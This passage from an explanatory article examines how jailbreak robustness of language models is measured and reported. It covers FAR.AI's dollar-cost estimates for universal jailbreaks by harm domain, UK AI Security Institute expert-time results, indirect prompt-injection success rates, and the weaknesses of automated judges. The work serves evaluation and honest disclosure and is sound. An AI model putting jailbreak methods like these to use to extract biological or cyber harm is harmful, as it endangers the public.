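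Timm and colleagues also used a more elaborate method to calculate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, confirms that it is reliable and gains little from near-duplicates. The ranking of models was much less sensitive to the method than any particular price was. The models stayed in the same order under this method and every variation they tried, but the order of the domains changed. By the simple average, cyber was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5, at $24. By the more elaborate method it cost $206, more than chemistry, explosives, or radiological and nuclear requests.

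The $14,000 figure, unlike the $58, is an estimated lower bound. When no attack worked, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate the least that a search would cost on average if a universal jailbreak did exist. Because this is an average, a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try. Timm and colleagues give the same bound, $14,200, in every case where they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. It reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the model, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust.

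FAR.AI acknowledges several other limits, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so the dollar figures indicate relative difficulty, not market prices. The testers left out attacks that adapt to the target and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

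The automated judge is a further weakness. In a hand-labelled sample, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. With that miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes, since ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 did meet the threshold. Someone should still check Grok 4.5's clean record in biology by hand.

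Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. But they could measure the share of successes the judge missed only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their sample contained no confirmed successes against the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The gap between dozens of universal jailbreaks and none is probably too large for the judge's errors to explain fully.

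FAR.AI also claims more in its announcement than in its technical report. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the randomly assembled jailbreaks worked in only one domain, and none was universal for biology.

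### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute instead measures attackers' effort in working time. It tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

Time is a helpful measure because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so asking only whether experts can break a model would not separate the models. The institute also sets a demanding standard, since its jailbreaks reliably extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

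The 40-fold increase is nevertheless a rough figure. For the earlier system, the expert used a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering it. For the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack. Part of the increase therefore comes from the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. That difference matters in practice because a novice can look up attacks too, but the increase doesn't mean that the later system's defences are 40 times as strong.

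The institute names neither system and does not say that they share a developer. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as "between model generations", which claims more than the evidence supports. If the two systems came from different companies, the comparison would show how much safeguards had improved in six months, but not that either company had improved its own.

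In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". In his example, the same model took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, so a developer could quote either number. He adds that attackers' methods become more sophisticated as defences improve. If the experts were more skilled by the time of the later test, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder the task had become.

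The experts may also have help that a real attacker lacks. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, the company gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions with some protections removed and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could study others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. Two tests are therefore comparable only if the experts had similar access in both.

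Two measures of how hard a model is to jailbreak can differ widely, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. FAR.AI's 1,500 static attacks produced no universal jailbreak. Yet according to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with those attacks before release, so the two results don't contradict each other. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard would still underestimate what a skilled team can do.

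### Writing the claim

Anyone who makes a claim about robustness should state which of these meanings the tester used. They should also report the versions and configuration of both models, the attack families, the budget, the judge, a margin of error, the over-refusal rates and the date, so that readers can judge whether the result applies to them.

The date of a result matters even when the models haven't changed. In June, Franco (2026) reported 1,620 successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and 702 on Fable 5 in the first version of AI4I's study. After AI4I replaced its judges, the counts in the September version were 1,315 and 620.

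Here is how a developer might report the invented test of role-play, encoding and persuasion:

> Between 14 and 18 September 2026 we attacked versions 1 and 2 of our assistant through the API, both with the product's system prompt, default filters and thinking on. Version 2 gave usable harmful help in 1% of role-play attacks, 1% of encoding attacks and 12% of persuasion attacks. Version 1 did so in 6% of each. We tried 1,000 new attacks of each type, once each, and the writers prepared them without seeing results for either version. A language model judged the answers, and a person confirmed every success it reported. The 95% margin of error on the difference between versions is 1.6 points for role-play and for encoding, and 2.5 points for persuasion. Version 2 refused 4% of harmless requests that used the same techniques, and version 1 refused 3%.

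This is six sentences longer than "our most robust assistant to date", but a bank whose customers try to talk the assistant into things it shouldn't do can now see that it should keep version 1 for now. The developer can still add that version 2 has the lower average under equal weights, as long as it states those weights.

Published claims are rarely this complete. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra states that "GPT‑6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors" and gives no rates. Elsewhere OpenAI reports how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol refused requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, and its system card gives the results on Gray Swan's injections. With those figures, the claim could read:

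In tests that OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted two kinds of attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. On 1,810 indirect prompt injections from Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol.

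The new version compares Astra with one named predecessor, limits the claim to two kinds of attack and drops the word "significantly", which suggests a statistical test. To complete the claim, OpenAI would need to add the attack families and number of attempts in the cyber set, the safeguards on Sol, the judge's error rates, both models' over-refusal rates and a margin of error for each difference.
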